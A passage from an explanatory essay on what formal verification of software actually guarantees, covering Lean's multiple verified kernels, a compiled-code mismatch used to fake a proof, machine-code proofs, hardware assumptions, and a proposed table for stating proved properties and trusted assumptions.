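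Lean's developers responded by adding kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close supervision. If the set theory behind the proof is consistent, no programming mistake in con-leche's checking algorithm can make it accept a contradiction. The compiler or runtime could still introduce an error, so the team used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved with Aeneas that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug. A user can now check a project with all the kernels in one command.

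Extra kernels check proofs, but they don't check that the compiled program matches the code in the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a piece at an impossibly distant position, the function returned an empty string according to its definition, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code, to derive a contradiction from this mismatch, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. `native_decide` adds an axiom that appears in Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses, so a normal final check would reject this proof. But an ordinary program with a valid proof could still have hit the same mismatch when it ran, and no axiom list would have shown it. The function has since been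 fixed.

### Proving the compiled program

One way to reduce these assumptions is to prove theorems about the machine code, as the Signal and OSS-Verify projects did. A compiler bug then doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the proof is about the compiler's output. If the binary includes the runtime and libraries, the proof covers those too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one processor model works for many programming languages, while proofs about source code need a separate model for each language.

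A proof about a program's machine code introduces new assumptions, because someone has to define formally what each processor instruction does to memory and what Linux does when a program asks for memory or reads a file. Keles considers the remaining trusted base huge. The processor model is at least easy to test by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip. A proof about the operating system's machine code could also remove the assumptions about Linux, but it would need a more detailed hardware model that covers devices, interrupts and power failures.

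A proof about machine code also covers only that exact file. The OSS-Verify theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, so someone who compiles the same library for an Intel laptop gets different machine code and has to trust the compiler again.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the physical chip. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs did not protect against Spectre and Meltdown. These attacks, published in 2018, read protected memory by exploiting the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The models used in proofs left out this behaviour.

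### Naming the property and the assumptions

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and say which properties of which program they have verified. When only a few research teams did this work, readers could rely on peer review and the teams' reputations to rule out trivial theorems. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, so readers can no longer rely on these safeguards. A bug report is easy to confirm by running the program on the input it names, but one bad definition can make a theorem about every input worthless, and the program's behaviour may not reveal the problem.

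Dubray's payment audit is a good example of a full statement. It describes the model, which has one order, one payment attempt and two amounts, and lists the failures that can occur in it, such as lost messages or a failed database write. It then goes through each property the software should have. The audit checked that every successful charge is either recorded or has some means of recovery, but it didn't check that recovery eventually happens. The main model could barely test for double charges because it had only one payment attempt. Dubray therefore built another model with two, which exposed a further gap.

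A statement for an AI-written program should also identify the exact version, the tools and the axioms, and describe how anyone has tested the assumptions. For lean-zip in April 2026, it might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | A named version of the Lean source, compiled with a named version of Lean |
| Proved | Decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data smaller than 1,024³ bytes |
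| Not proved | Anything about the archive parser, or that compressed data is smaller |
| Proof check | The kernels that accepted the proof, and the axioms it uses |
| Outside code | None, unless the user turns on the optional link to the C library zlib, which the proofs don't cover |
| Trusted without proof | Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler, the operating system and the processor |
| Tests of the trusted parts | 105 million fuzzing runs, which found one runtime bug and one parser crash |

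Most of these entries are the same for every Lean program, so a reader who knows Lean could skip to the others. The third row would have shown them the risk from untrusted ZIP files before anyone ran a fuzzer.
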